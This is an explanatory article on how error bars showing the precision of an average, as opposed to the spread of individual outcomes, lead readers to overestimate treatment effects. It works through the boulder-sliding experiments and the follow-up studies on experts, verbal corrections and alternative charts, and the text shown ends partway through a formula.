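# Daniel G. Goldstein on how visualizing uncertainty can mislead readers about effects

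## What is the difference between a precisely known average and a predictable outcome?

Scientists usually chart the result of an experiment by drawing a point for each group's average and an error bar through it, a line whose length shows some kind of uncertainty. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020), Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman found that lay readers who saw bars for the precision of the average overestimated how much a treatment would do for one person. These readers also offered more money for the treatment than readers who saw bars for the spread of individual results.

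Goldstein announced the paper on the blog Decision Science News with a mock haiku: "People confuse a well-estimated mean with a certain outcome." Inferential uncertainty is how imprecisely researchers know a summary of a population, such as its average. Outcome variability is how much individuals differ around that average. (The 2020 paper uses the term "outcome uncertainty". *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, a 2023 follow-up by Zhang, Heck and colleagues including Hofman and Goldstein, uses "outcome variability".) Collecting more data shrinks inferential uncertainty but doesn't reduce outcome variability. Someone who measures enough men and women can estimate the average height of each group to within a millimetre, but the next man's height will be as hard to guess as before.

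How useful the average is depends on who is deciding. A health ministry treating a million people can reasonably plan around it, but a patient gets only one outcome, which may be far from the average.

### One example, worked through

Hofman and colleagues built their experiments around an invented sport in which two players slide boulders across ice and the longer slide wins. Slides average 100 metres with the standard boulder and 104 metres with a special boulder that players can rent. Single slides with either boulder follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, and the researchers simulated 1,000 slides with each.

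The standard deviation (SD) measures the spread of individual outcomes. To compute it from n observations, take each one's distance from the average, square the distances, add them up, divide by n − 1 and take the square root:

SD = √( Σ(x − average)² / (n − 1) )

In a normal distribution about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one SD of the average, and about 95% within 1.96 SDs.

The standard error (SE) measures the imprecision of the average itself:

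SE = SD / √n

With 1,000 slides, the standard error is 15.3 / √1,000, or about 0.48 metres. It is much smaller than the standard deviation because long and short slides largely cancel out in the average. If someone repeated the exercise many times with 1,000 new slides each time, the averages would have a standard deviation of about half a metre, but single slides would still have a standard deviation of about 15 metres.

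Each measure has its own kind of error bar. A 95% confidence interval (CI) is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here ±0.95 metres. The standard boulder's interval runs from about 99.05 to 100.95 metres and the special boulder's from 103.05 to 104.95, so the intervals are more than two metres apart. The "95%" means that, over many repeated samples, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true average.

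In the paper, a 95% prediction interval (PI) is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Here that is ±30 metres, which gives intervals of 70 to 130 metres and 74 to 134 metres that overlap almost entirely.

A statistician would object that this prediction interval is slightly too short, because it treats the average as known exactly. The strict version adds the two sources of variance, SD²/n for the average and SD² for the individual, which gives

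average ± t × SD × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is a multiplier close to 1.96 in large samples. At n = 1,000 the extra term under the root lengthens each arm of the bar by a centimetre and a half. At n = 10 it would matter: the strict interval would be about ±36 metres. Runestone Academy's *Healthy Body Temperatures*, a textbook exercise, applies the formula to 130 healthy adults with an average temperature of 98.25°F and an SD of 0.73. The CI for the average is 98.12 to 98.38°F, and the PI for one adult is 96.79 to 99.71. A person with a reading of 98.6 who consulted the CI would conclude that something was wrong with them. The exercise adds a warning that prediction intervals depend on the outcomes really being normally distributed, and that a large sample does not cure the problem if they are not.

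Two more numbers describe the size of the boulder's advantage. Cohen's d is the difference between the averages in units of the SD:

d = (average with treatment − average without) / SD = 4 / 15.3 ≈ 0.26

Hofman and colleagues chose a value near 0.25 because effects of about that size are typical in psychology, neuroscience and medicine. When the two groups' standard deviations differ, researchers pool them into one.

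The probability of superiority is the chance that a random outcome with the treatment beats a random outcome without it. Given raw data, one can compare every treated outcome with every untreated one and count the share of wins. With normal distributions there is a shortcut. The gap between a special slide and a standard slide averages 4 metres. Both slides vary, and their variances add, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(15.3² + 15.3²) = 15.3√2, or about 21.6 metres. The special boulder wins whenever the gap is above zero, and the chance of that is

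Φ( 4 / (15.3√2) ) = Φ(0.185) ≈ 57%

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. In general the formula is Φ(d/√2), which *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect-size measures, gives under the name "common language effect size". A player who rents the special boulder therefore wins 57 contests in 100 against an equal opponent, where the standard boulder would win 50.

A reader who thinks the confidence intervals show where single slides land would take the spread of slides to be 0.48 metres instead of 15.3. The same formula then gives Φ(4 / (0.48√2)), which means the special boulder would lose about once in 400 million contests. Even without the calculation, the special boulder appears to win every time because the two bars are so far apart.

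The size of this error depends on the sample, as the following figures for the same two boulders show. Each PI is calculated with the paper's simple formula.

| Slides per boulder | SE | 95% CI | 95% PI | Chance of winning | Chance of winning if the CI were the range of slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.84 m | ±9.48 m | ±30 m | 57% | 72% |
| 100 | 1.53 m | ±3.00 m | ±30 m | 57% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 m | ±0.95 m | ±30 m | 57% | over 99.99% |
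| 100,000 | 0.05 m | ±0.09 m | ±30 m | 57% | over 99.99% |

Going from 1,000 slides to 100,000 makes the confidence intervals ten times shorter but doesn't change the 57%. Mistaking these intervals for the spread of individual outcomes inflates Cohen's d by a factor of √n, so readers who make this mistake overestimate the effect more when the study is larger.

In the textbook chapter *Visualizing uncertainty*, Claus Wilke shows the same effect in real data by comparing expert ratings of 125 Canadian chocolate bars with ratings of 38 Swiss ones. The averages and standard deviations are about the same, but the Swiss confidence intervals are much wider, only because the experts rated fewer Swiss bars. A reader who mistook those intervals for the spread of quality would conclude that Canadian chocolate is more consistent, but the data don't show that.

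### Why the two kinds of bar are easy to confuse

The simplest reason is that the different kinds of error bar look identical. *Error bars*, a statistics column by Krzywinski and Altman (2013) in *Nature Methods*, showed three pairs of averages whose bars had the same length and just touched. The bars stood for the SD in one pair, the SE in another and the 95% CI in the last. With ten observations per group, the evidence for a difference ranged from very strong to almost none. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if the true averages were equal) was 0.0003 for the SD bars, 0.005 for the CIs and 0.17 for the SE bars.

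Plotting software makes this worse by fitting the vertical axis to the bars. In the boulder charts, the axis runs from 99 to 105 metres when the bars are CIs and from 70 to 130 when they are PIs, so the same four-metre advantage fills two-thirds of the height of the first chart and one-fifteenth of the second. In principle, the charts hold the same information if the reader knows the sample size, but recovering the spread of slides from a CI requires stretching the bar by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, which would extend it far off the page.

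Convention is little help in interpreting error bars because it varies by field and even within a single journal, so a reader used to one literature can misread another. In the 2012 volume of *Nature Methods*, Krzywinski and Altman found that 49% of error bars showed the SE and 45% the SD. (The 2020 paper cites this survey but prints 42% for the SD.) Another 5% had no explanation in the legend, and only one figure used a 95% CI. In physiology, *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* found that 77.6% of papers with bar graphs showed the average with its SE and 15.3% showed it with the SD. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* reports that standard errors are most common in *Science* and the *Nature* journals, while confidence intervals are most common in two leading medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*.

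Authors also confuse the standard error with the standard deviation, or at least use them interchangeably. Wullschleger, Aghlmandi and colleagues (2014), in *High Incorrect Use of the Standard Error of the Mean (SEM)*, checked all 441 original articles that three cardiovascular journals published in 2012. They found that 64% of the articles used the standard error at least once to describe how the data varied, when they should have used the standard deviation. Some authors may have been following custom. The standard error is also always smaller, which makes a figure look tidier.

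### Misreadings documented before 2020

Psychologists already knew that even researchers struggle with error bars. For *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to move two averages with error bars on a website until the difference seemed just statistically significant (p < 0.05). At that threshold, standard error bars need a gap of roughly one standard error between them, whereas 95% confidence intervals can overlap by as much as half the length of one arm. Many of the 473 respondents did not adequately distinguish the two types of bar, and Krzywinski and Altman report that only 22% came within a factor of two of the correct separation.

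Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, tested understanding with words instead of pictures. They told psychologists and psychology students that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4, then asked them to mark six statements about it true or false. All six were false by the strict definition. Researchers endorsed 3.45 of them on average, about the same as the 3.51 endorsed by first-year students who had never taken a class in statistical inference. Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and those who rated themselves as more experienced in statistics did no better.

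The result is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because part of the score reflects a dispute over what "confident" means. Critics objected that respondents may have understood some of the statements in a sense that makes them correct, and Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*. The critics have a point about at least one statement, which expressed 95% confidence that the true average lay inside the professor's interval. Endorsing it counted as an error, and 55% of researchers did so, yet Runestone Academy teaches students to interpret their own interval in much the same terms.

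More important for the boulder problem, all six statements were about the average, not individual outcomes. A person could get every one right and still picture the interval as the range of single results, or get most of them wrong and never make that mistake. The closest earlier work to the 2020 finding is a 2005 study by Fiona Fidler, which Hoekstra and colleagues summarise. Fidler's students misread a CI in more than half of the cases. Some thought it covered all the scores in the sample, or those within one SD of the average, which is the boulder mistake. Others thought it showed where the sample average might plausibly lie. The summary gives a single figure for all these misreadings, so it is hard to say how common the boulder mistake was.

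There is also evidence of the opposite confusion. Hofman and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Hullman and others in which laypeople, given the statistics of one sample, greatly overestimated how much the average would vary between repetitions of the study.

Earlier studies had not compared the two displays. Researchers had generally picked one kind of uncertainty and tested which drawing of it people understood best, or whether they understood it at all. The 2020 paper kept the data fixed and varied the kind of uncertainty shown. Participants were randomly assigned to see the boulders with either confidence intervals or prediction intervals, and everyone then answered the same questions about what the special boulder was worth and how often it would win. The two charts also had different axes, so the second experiment added a chart with the short confidence intervals on the long axis.

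## What did the 2020 experiments find?

Participants in both experiments imagined that they were athletes facing an equally skilled opponent, Blorg, in one last boulder-sliding contest. The winner would get 250 "Ice Dollars" and the loser would get nothing. Participants could rent the special boulder, and Hofman and colleagues told them that this was within the rules and that Blorg would have a standard one. The researchers then showed them a captioned chart of both boulders and asked the most they would pay for the special boulder, and then how many contests out of 100 they would win with each boulder.

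Participants gave their price on a slider from 0 to 250. The researchers started it at 250 because they wanted people to give the most they would pay, and participants had to move it to continue. The question about the standard boulder served as an attention check. Equal players with equal boulders each win half the time, so the researchers excluded anyone who gave an answer other than 50. They had registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, predicting that answers would differ between displays but not which display would produce higher ones.

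### Confidence intervals against prediction intervals

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 2,400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They removed 49 who had taken part in a pilot, which left 2,351, and 1,743 of those passed the attention check. The researchers assigned each person a chart with CIs or PIs and also randomized the caption. About half read a caption that explained only the intervals in their chart, and the rest read one that explained both kinds.

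Among people with matching captions, those who saw CIs offered 80 Ice Dollars on average and those who saw PIs offered 50 (Cohen's d = 0.57). Their estimates of the chance of winning with the special boulder differed more, at 86% with CIs and 67% with PIs (d = 1.29). The true chance is 57%, so both groups were too optimistic, the CI group by 29 points and the PI group by 10.

The fuller captions narrowed both gaps but did not close them. Offers averaged 72 with CIs and 54 with PIs (d = 0.36), and d for the estimated chance of winning fell to 0.40. Everyone in this half of the experiment had the same information in words, so the remaining difference comes from the chart. With matching captions, neither the caption nor the chart directly showed people who saw CIs how widely single slides vary. The difference between 86% and 67% therefore came from the chart and its caption together, and much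 of it goes away once the caption reports the spread.

### Four displays and two effect sizes

The second experiment used matching captions throughout and compared four displays. Two were the CI and PI charts from the first experiment. The third showed the short CIs on the long PI axis. The fourth was a hypothetical outcome plot (HOP), an animation in which each frame shows one random slide with each boulder.

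Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, proposed HOPs as a display that people can read by counting. A viewer can estimate the probability of superiority by noting how often the special boulder lands farther, without needing any statistics. But a precise estimate takes a lot of watching. The boulder animation ran at 2.5 frames a second and took more than six minutes to repeat. Someone who watched for 20 seconds would see 50 pairs of slides. The share of wins in 50 pairs has a standard error of √(0.57 × 0.43 / 50), or 7 percentage points, which is as large as the special boulder's advantage over even odds.

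The researchers recruited another 2,400 people, of whom 1,830 passed the attention check. They randomly assigned each person one display and one of two effect sizes. The small effect was the same four-metre advantage as before. For the large effect, the special boulder averaged 116 metres, which gives a Cohen's d of about 1. The researchers put its chance of winning at 76%.

For the small effect, people offered an average of 88 Ice Dollars when shown confidence intervals (CIs), 70 when shown CIs on the longer axis, 52 when shown prediction intervals (PIs) and 49 when shown hypothetical outcome plots (HOPs). Neither offers nor estimated chances of winning differed significantly between PIs and HOPs.

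That tie was unexpected because HOPs had done much better than error bars in the 2015 study. Participants in that study estimated how often a vial of seawater would contain more of one chemical than of another, and their answers were much more accurate with HOPs than with error bars covering 95% of the vials. In one case the right answer was about 75%, and over half of the 96 people who saw error bars guessed about 50 points too low, so they had the direction wrong. Hofman and colleagues found that very few of their own participants made this mistake, and they suspect that the question about the standard boulder prevented it. Someone who has just typed 50 for the standard boulder will probably give a higher number for the better one. PIs may do less well against HOPs when readers get no such hint.

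Readers underestimated the difference between a modest advantage and a big one. The true chance of winning was 19 points higher for the large effect than for the small one. Estimates rose by 10 points among people who saw PIs or HOPs, who overestimated the chance for the small effect and were roughly right about the large one. Among people who saw CIs, estimates rose by only 3 points.

Some of that insensitivity is a ceiling effect. The most common answer in the CI group was close to 100% even for the small effect, so those estimates had little room to rise. The 3-point difference is therefore weak evidence that CI readers cannot distinguish effect sizes. It is more troubling that many people were almost certain of winning with a boulder that wins 57 times in 100.

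### The slides that participants pictured

Typed percentages are a crude measure of belief because people like round numbers, and many participants in the first experiment had given answers such as 75. The second experiment therefore ended with a drawing task that used the Distribution Builder, a tool Goldstein had developed with William Sharpe and others and used in research on retirement investing. Users place 100 balls in a row of bins on the screen to show how often they expect each outcome to occur.

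Earlier evidence suggested that people express their beliefs well this way. Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, showed 619 people a rapid sequence of 100 numbers and asked what another 100 from the same source would look like. People who drew their prediction with balls were more accurate than those who answered direct questions about the average, the extremes and points in between.

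In the boulder experiment, participants filled 20 bins for each boulder after the charts and statistics had left the screen. All groups got the averages about right, but they differed in how much spread they drew. With the small effect, the average SD was about 11 metres for people who had seen CIs on either axis and about 17.5 metres for those who had seen PIs or HOPs. The true SD is 15.3 metres, so CI readers underestimated how much the slides varied and the others slightly overestimated it.

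An SD of 11 metres is still more than 20 times the 0.48 metres a reader would get by taking the CI for the spread of single slides, so CI readers as a group did not simply make that mistake. But individual readers probably differed widely. If everyone had drawn slides with an SD of 11 metres and averages 4 metres apart, the special boulder would have won Φ(4 / (11√2)), or about 60% of the time. Yet when the researchers calculated a chance of winning from each person's balls, the results came close to the much higher chances people had typed earlier. This could happen if some people drew two narrow piles that barely overlapped while others drew wide ones.

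### Separating the axis from the bars

The rescaled CI chart has the same bars and caption as the ordinary one, so comparing the two shows the effect of the axis alone.

Rescaling the axis lowered the average offer for the small effect from 88 to 70 Ice Dollars, and switching to PIs lowered it further to 52, so the axis accounts for half of the gap in offers. Rescaling had much less effect on the estimated chance of winning. The difference between the two CI charts was barely significant, with an absolute t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 2.24. For the difference between rescaled CIs and PIs, the t-statistic was over 16.8. Since the groups were of similar size, the axis can account for at most about an eighth of the gap. In the chances calculated from the balls, the two CI charts did not differ significantly.

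One explanation is that people set their price partly by how big the difference looks but judge their chances by whether the bars overlap. Rescaling makes the four-metre difference look ten times smaller, but the two short bars still don't overlap. The experiment can't confirm this, partly because people who saw PIs also read a different caption. It does suggest that if an author stretches the axis but keeps the CIs, most of the error in readers' probability estimates will remain.

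Neither experiment included a group that saw the averages with no error bars, so the results cannot show whether CIs raise people's estimates or PIs lower them. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), a later paper by two of the same researchers, included such a group. It found that people can substantially overestimate a treatment's effect when they see only the difference between averages, and that adding CIs can make this worse.

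### Did participants overpay?

Hofman and colleagues judged offers against what a risk-neutral player would pay, meaning someone who cares only about average winnings. The special boulder raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, which makes it worth

250 × (0.57 − 0.50) = 17.5 Ice Dollars

and the large effect makes it worth 250 × (0.76 − 0.50) = 65. By this standard every group overpaid for the small effect. Even the HOP group's 49 is nearly three times the benchmark.

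There are several reasons not to take that literally. Someone who badly wants to win could reasonably offer more than 17.5 without misreading anything. The Ice Dollars were also imaginary, and participants received a flat fee of 75 cents in the first experiment and a dollar in the second, so a generous offer cost them nothing. The slider started at 250, which may well have raised offers, since people often adjust too little from a starting point.

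But these influences were the same for every group, so they don't explain why people offered 30 Ice Dollars more after seeing CIs. The experiments are good evidence that the display changed what people would pay, because the researchers assigned the displays at random, but they are much weaker evidence that any group offered too much.

The same caution applies to the large effect, where offers with PIs and HOPs came close to the benchmark of 65. This is weak evidence that those displays helped, because people who always offer about 50 or 60 will look well calibrated when the right answer is in that range. The benchmark rose by 47.5 Ice Dollars between the two effect sizes, while the PI group's average offer rose by far less, from 52 to somewhere near 65.

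In the first experiment, both groups' offers were roughly sensible given how often they expected to win. The CI group with matching captions expected to win 86% of the time. A risk-neutral player with that belief would pay 250 × (0.86 − 0.50), or 90 Ice Dollars, and the group offered 80. The PI group expected to win 67% of the time, for which a risk-neutral player would pay 42.5, and it offered 50. If CI readers overpaid, it was mainly because they misjudged their chances.

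Hullman, a co-author of the 2020 paper, has since criticised how researchers draw conclusions from experiments of this general kind. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision, including how the researchers would score it. They checked 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions made with AI assistance, and found that only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

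The boulder experiments pass part of this test. Hullman and colleagues cite the 2020 paper for a task in which the chart gives readers the probabilities they need. This is clearly true of PIs and HOPs but doubtful for CIs, because readers would have to know to multiply the length of the bars by √1,000. The scoring is a bigger problem because, with flat pay, every offer earns the same amount, so no offer is better than any other except within the story.

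The first experiment is also limited because everyone saw the same data. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, exclude such single-trial studies from their method for measuring how much a chart helps. If the data never vary, an ideal participant who knew the design would do just as well without looking at the chart. The second experiment avoids this objection because it used two effect sizes.

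The comparison between displays is still valid, because Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that one condition changed people's answers, even if the task was loosely defined. They object to calling the answers bad. That objection is fair for the offers, but much weaker for the estimated chances of winning and the drawn distributions. The correct answers there, 57% and 15.3 metres, are facts about the simulated slides and don't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, although participants had no financial reason to be accurate on these measures either.

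### Exclusions and reading strategies

The attention check removed 26% of participants in the first experiment and 24% in the second. Participants took it after seeing the chart, so if one chart confused more people than another, the check would have removed different sorts of people from each group, and the remaining groups would not be strictly comparable. Hofman and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their main analyses with the excluded participants included, so the exclusions probably didn't produce the differences.

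It is less clear how people got from a chart to an answer. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that existing research offers little insight into this, and they did not ask participants to explain their reasoning. Kale, Kay and Hullman did ask in another 2020 experiment, reported in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. Participants decided whether to pay for a new player in a fantasy sports game, with real bonuses for good decisions. All of the charts showed the variability of individual outcomes. Of the 442 people who gave usable descriptions of their method, 62% mentioned only the distance between the two distributions. Only 8% said they considered this distance relative to the spread, which a correct judgment requires.

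HOPs did not change this much. Only 16% of the people who saw them reported counting how often the two outcomes swapped order, even though the display is meant for such counting. Their estimates of the probability of superiority were off by 14.0 points on average, compared with 14.8 for people who saw intervals covering 95% of outcomes. This may be another reason HOPs and PIs tied in the boulder experiment.

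In the sports game, however, people underestimated the effects with every display, while in the boulder experiments even PI readers overestimated the small effect. Kale and colleagues tested effects of up to 95% on a fixed axis, where a strong effect could look small if the outcomes had little spread. Showing outcome variability therefore does not guarantee accurate estimates, and the direction of the error can depend on the size of the effect and the scale of the chart.

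Judging by distance would explain why rescaling the axis lowered offers for the boulder, but not why CI readers stayed so confident of winning when the distance on the page had almost vanished. People may use different cues for the two questions. Kale and colleagues found some support for this, since many participants who estimated probabilities poorly still made good decisions. Hofman and colleagues suggest tracking readers' eye movements or asking them to think aloud. For HOPs, they propose testing whether each person's estimate follows the share of wins in the frames that person watched, as it should if viewers pick up frequencies from the animation.

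## Are experts misled too, and what corrects the mistake?

The boulder experiments tested laypeople. Experts work with error bars all the time, so their training might protect them from the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested this in three preregistered, randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty.

Each participant saw the same scientific findings with inferential uncertainty only, outcome variability only, or both, then answered questions about how large and how important the findings were. Experts who saw only inferential uncertainty could overestimate treatment effects substantially, and showing both kinds of uncertainty made judgments more accurate. The experiments randomly assigned the charts but not the participants' training, so they show that experts can still make the error but don't establish how much expertise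 reduces it.

On average, showing both kinds also did not appear to change experts' other impressions of the results. This matters because authors may worry that showing a wide spread of outcomes will make a solid finding look weak.

Experts may well know the formula for the standard error and still not apply it when they glance at a chart. In related work on p-values, *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data*, Hermer and Irwin (2023) found that p-values led biologists at every level of experience to report that an ambiguous graph showed a strong result. Like a short confidence interval, a small p-value can reflect a large sample rather than a large effect. With 1,000 slides per boulder, even the modest four-metre advantage has a p-value of about 5 in a billion. In *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*,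 Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel also found mistakes about p-values among people with substantial statistical education who use statistics in their work.

Doctors also overestimate what treatments do for individuals when no chart is involved. Morgan and Pineles (2021), in *Clinician Conceptualization of the Benefits of Treatments for Individual Patients*, surveyed 542 clinicians and found that most significantly overestimated the benefits of common therapies. Those who expected more benefit were also more likely to treat similar patients, which suggests that these beliefs matter for treatment. The survey did not test error bars, which may have nothing to do with the beliefs.

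### Corrections in words

Kim and colleagues looked for corrections that a scientist or journalist could fit into a sentence. They ran four preregistered experiments with nearly 5,000 Mechanical Turk workers, using the four-metre boulder advantage and the 250 Ice Dollar prize from the 2020 paper.

The first experiment measured the problem. The researchers randomly assigned 750 people to learn one of the following:

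- that the special boulder slid farther on average
- that it slid 4 metres farther
- that it slid 4% farther
- both averages with their 95% CIs, in words
- the same averages and CIs, in words and a chart

All five groups overestimated the chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points. The group that saw the CI chart overestimated it most, at around 90% when the true chance was 57%. Its offers were also the farthest from the risk-neutral price of 17.5 Ice Dollars, off by more than 66 on average, compared with 41 for people who read "4%". But its offers were not significantly farther off than those of people who saw the CIs in words, or who learned only that the boulder was better.

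These results don't show that percentages are a good way to report effects. The first three groups didn't have enough information to work out the right answer, and the 4% figure may have done well only because it sounds small and the effect happened to be small. If single slides had a standard deviation of one metre, the same 4% advantage would win more than 99% of contests.

When asked why they had offered what they did, about 68% of people in this experiment said they cared only about the prize money, 21% said they cared about both the money and the feeling of winning, and 7% said they cared only about the feeling. So the pleasure of winning probably explains only some of the overpayment.

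In the second experiment, 1,800 people saw the CI chart, gave a price and a chance of winning, and could then revise both. Before revising, a control group got no new information, while everyone else read one of five statements.

| Statement | What it told people | Reduction in pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of superiority | You would win about 57 contests in 100 | 53% on average, the largest |
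| Height analogy | The special boulder wins about as often as a random 16-year-old American woman is taller than a random 15-year-old | Not significantly different from the largest |
| Variance | About 95% of slides would land between 70 and 130 metres with one boulder, and 74 and 134 with the other | Not significantly different from the largest |
| Weather analogy | The special boulder wins about as often as 15 February is warmer than 15 January in New York | Significantly smaller |
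| Category | The difference is small compared with how much slides vary | Significantly smaller |

The control group mostly kept its answers, so the invitation to revise did not produce the improvement by itself. All five statements also improved estimates of the chance of winning, though people who read "57 contests in 100" only had to remember the number. The statements did not fully correct the mistake, as average offers stayed well above 17.5 even after revision.

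One weakness is that the experiments used a single small effect, which nearly everyone overestimated at first, so any statement that lowered people's answers would have looked like a correction. The category statement is some evidence against this worry, because it described the difference as "small" and still helped less than the probability of superiority. A better test would include a large effect, where a good statement should leave high estimates unchanged. Readers of a real article also don't usually give an estimate before they learn about the spread, so the remedies could work better or worse for them.

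Kim and colleagues took the height analogy from the statistician Jacob Cohen and confirmed with national health data that it matched the boulder's 57%. The analogy seems to work because people can judge the comparison fairly well. When the researchers asked how often the older woman would be taller, the average answer was within a few points of the truth. Answers about New York's weather were less accurate and varied more, which fits the smaller benefit of that analogy. Presumably it would help little if a reader had never experienced a New York winter.

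The third experiment, with 1,200 people, tested whether two statements work better than one. Everyone read the probability of superiority along with one of the other four statements, and no combination did significantly better than the probability alone. The fourth experiment, with another 1,200 people, replaced the initial CI chart with the other four formats from the first experiment. Compared with the earlier control group, reading the probability of superiority reduced pricing errors by 26% among people who had started with "4%" and by 39 to 41% in the other groups.

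Kim and colleagues also reported their own result in the format they recommend. In 62% of comparisons, an error in price made without the information about outcomes was larger than one made with it. That is about as often as a random 18-year-old American woman is taller than a random 13-year-old. The effect of adding the information can also be described as cutting errors in half, which sounds much more impressive.

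They advise authors to give the probability of superiority as a count ("57 times out of 100") and to consider adding the variance or an analogy. Many authors already have the numbers to do this. Of 49 award-winning papers with quantitative experiments at CHI 2020, the human-computer interaction conference where the boulder paper appeared, 29 gave standard deviations in the text but only 8 reported any effect size. In their charts, 14 papers showed inferential uncertainty and 11 showed outcome variability.

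### Corrections on the chart

A chart can also show outcomes as dots that readers can count. The fantasy sports experiment by Kale and colleagues tested 622 people on eight displays, and people judged most accurately with quantile dotplots. These show the likely outcomes as 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance. People who saw them without a marked average misjudged the probability of superiority by 8.6 percentage points on average. Smooth density curves came second with an error of 12.4 points, ahead of HOPs and 95% intervals.

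The other four displays were the same designs with a line marking each average. Kale and colleagues suspected that the line would draw attention away from the spread, but it did little harm to estimates. When outcomes varied little relative to the axis, the line increased the error by 0.8 points. When they varied more, the line increased the error by 0.3 points for HOPs but reduced it by 1.0 for density curves and 1.5 for intervals. An author who wants to mark the average probably needn't worry much about its effect on readers' estimates.

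Participants made the best estimates with dotplots, but not always the best decisions. They could pay $1 million of game money for a player who might help them win $3.17 million, which was worth doing if the probability of superiority was above 74%. With little variation, they decided about equally well with dotplots that marked the average and density curves that didn't. With more variation, they bought players too readily with every display, and marking the average made this somewhat worse.

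Readers may also find one format easier but read another more accurately. *How to communicate evidence to teachers*, a conference paper from April 2026, compared two ways of presenting effect sizes to 118 teachers. One was a half-eye plot, which combines a density curve with a point and an interval. The other was a sentence giving Cohen's U3, the share of the untreated group that falls below the treated group's average (about 60% for the special boulder). Teachers made more accurate estimates from the plots but found the sentences more informative and easier to understand. This is a reason not to choose a format by asking readers which they prefer.

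In *Dispersion vs Disparity*, Holder and Xiong (2022) tested a different consequence of hiding the spread. They suspected that readers who see only group averages will think of each group as uniform and then blame a gap between groups on the character of the people in them. Participants saw charts of social outcomes such as wages, with no information about causes. They then rated personal explanations (one group works harder) and external ones (one group works in more expensive restaurants) from 0 to 100.

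In the first experiment, 329 people saw either bars showing averages or a jitter plot, which shows each person as a dot. Agreement with personal explanations was 7 points higher with the bars, while agreement with external explanations did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, with 434 people, agreement with personal explanations was again 7 points higher for averages alone than for averages with prediction intervals. It was also 5 points higher for averages alone than for jitter plots, but that difference was not significant.

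The third experiment, with 281 people, is the closest to the 2020 paper because it compared CIs with PIs. People who saw CIs rated their agreement with personal explanations 5 points higher (p = 0.04). This supports Holder and Xiong's hypothesis, as they say, but only weakly. Ratings of both types of explanation combined did not differ significantly (p = 0.061), and there was no good evidence that the choice of interval affected personal explanations more than external ones (p = 0.40). The researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 39% chance of detecting an overall difference of the size they observed. The evidence that bare averages encourage personal explanations is considerably stronger than the evidence that CIs do so more than PIs.

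### When confidence intervals are the right choice

CIs still help readers judge whether an average difference is real, which PIs barely do. Suppose one study measured 10 slides per boulder, another measured 1,000, and both found a four-metre advantage. Their PIs would look nearly the same. But the advantage in the small study has a standard error of 4.84 × √2, or about 6.8 metres, so luck could easily have produced it. In the large study the standard error is 0.68 metres, which makes luck an implausible explanation.

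This matters most to people who make decisions for a population. A league that rented the special boulder for a million contests against equal opponents would win about 70,000 more of them, so it would care whether the advantage existed.

PIs can also make a worthwhile difference hard to see. An advantage of half a metre would take up less than 1% of a 60-metre axis and raise the chance of winning a boulder contest only from 50% to 50.9%. Over a million contests, that is still about 9,000 extra wins. If the outcome were survival instead, readers would want the chart to show that difference.

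Kim and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that outcome variability matters less in some situations, and they propose adding information about outcomes alongside CIs. The results from Zhang and colleagues support showing both.

Putting both intervals on one axis works better than it might seem. With 10 slides per boulder, the CIs are easy to see. With 1,000, they shrink almost to dots, but imprecision is then a minor concern. For small differences, an author can add a second panel, with its own scale, that shows the difference and its CI. In this example, the difference is 4 metres, with a CI from about 2.7 to 5.3.

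### Variation in outcomes and variation in effects

Patients can't learn from a chart, even one that shows both intervals, how likely the treatment is to help them. In the boulder contest, a player needs the probability of superiority, because the opponent is someone else whose slide varies independently. But a patient wants to compare two outcomes for the same person, one with the treatment and one without.

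Take five patients whose scores without treatment would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where higher is better. With treatment, the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, but there are many ways to match those scores to patients. Three of them are:

| Patient | Without treatment | With treatment, case 1 | With treatment, case 2 | With treatment, case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
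| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

In case 1 everyone gains a point. In case 2 patient A gains five points and nobody else gains anything. In case 3 two patients gain four points each and the other three get worse. The average gain is one point and the two sets of scores are the same in every case, so the CIs, PIs and probability of superiority are too. A treated score is higher than an untreated one in 15 of the 25 possible pairs, so the probability of superiority is 60%, but the share of patients who benefit is 100% in case 1, 20% in case 2 and 40% in case 3.

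The same problem exists with bell curves. If each person's two outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with equal standard deviations, the share who benefit is

Φ( d / √(2(1 − r)) )

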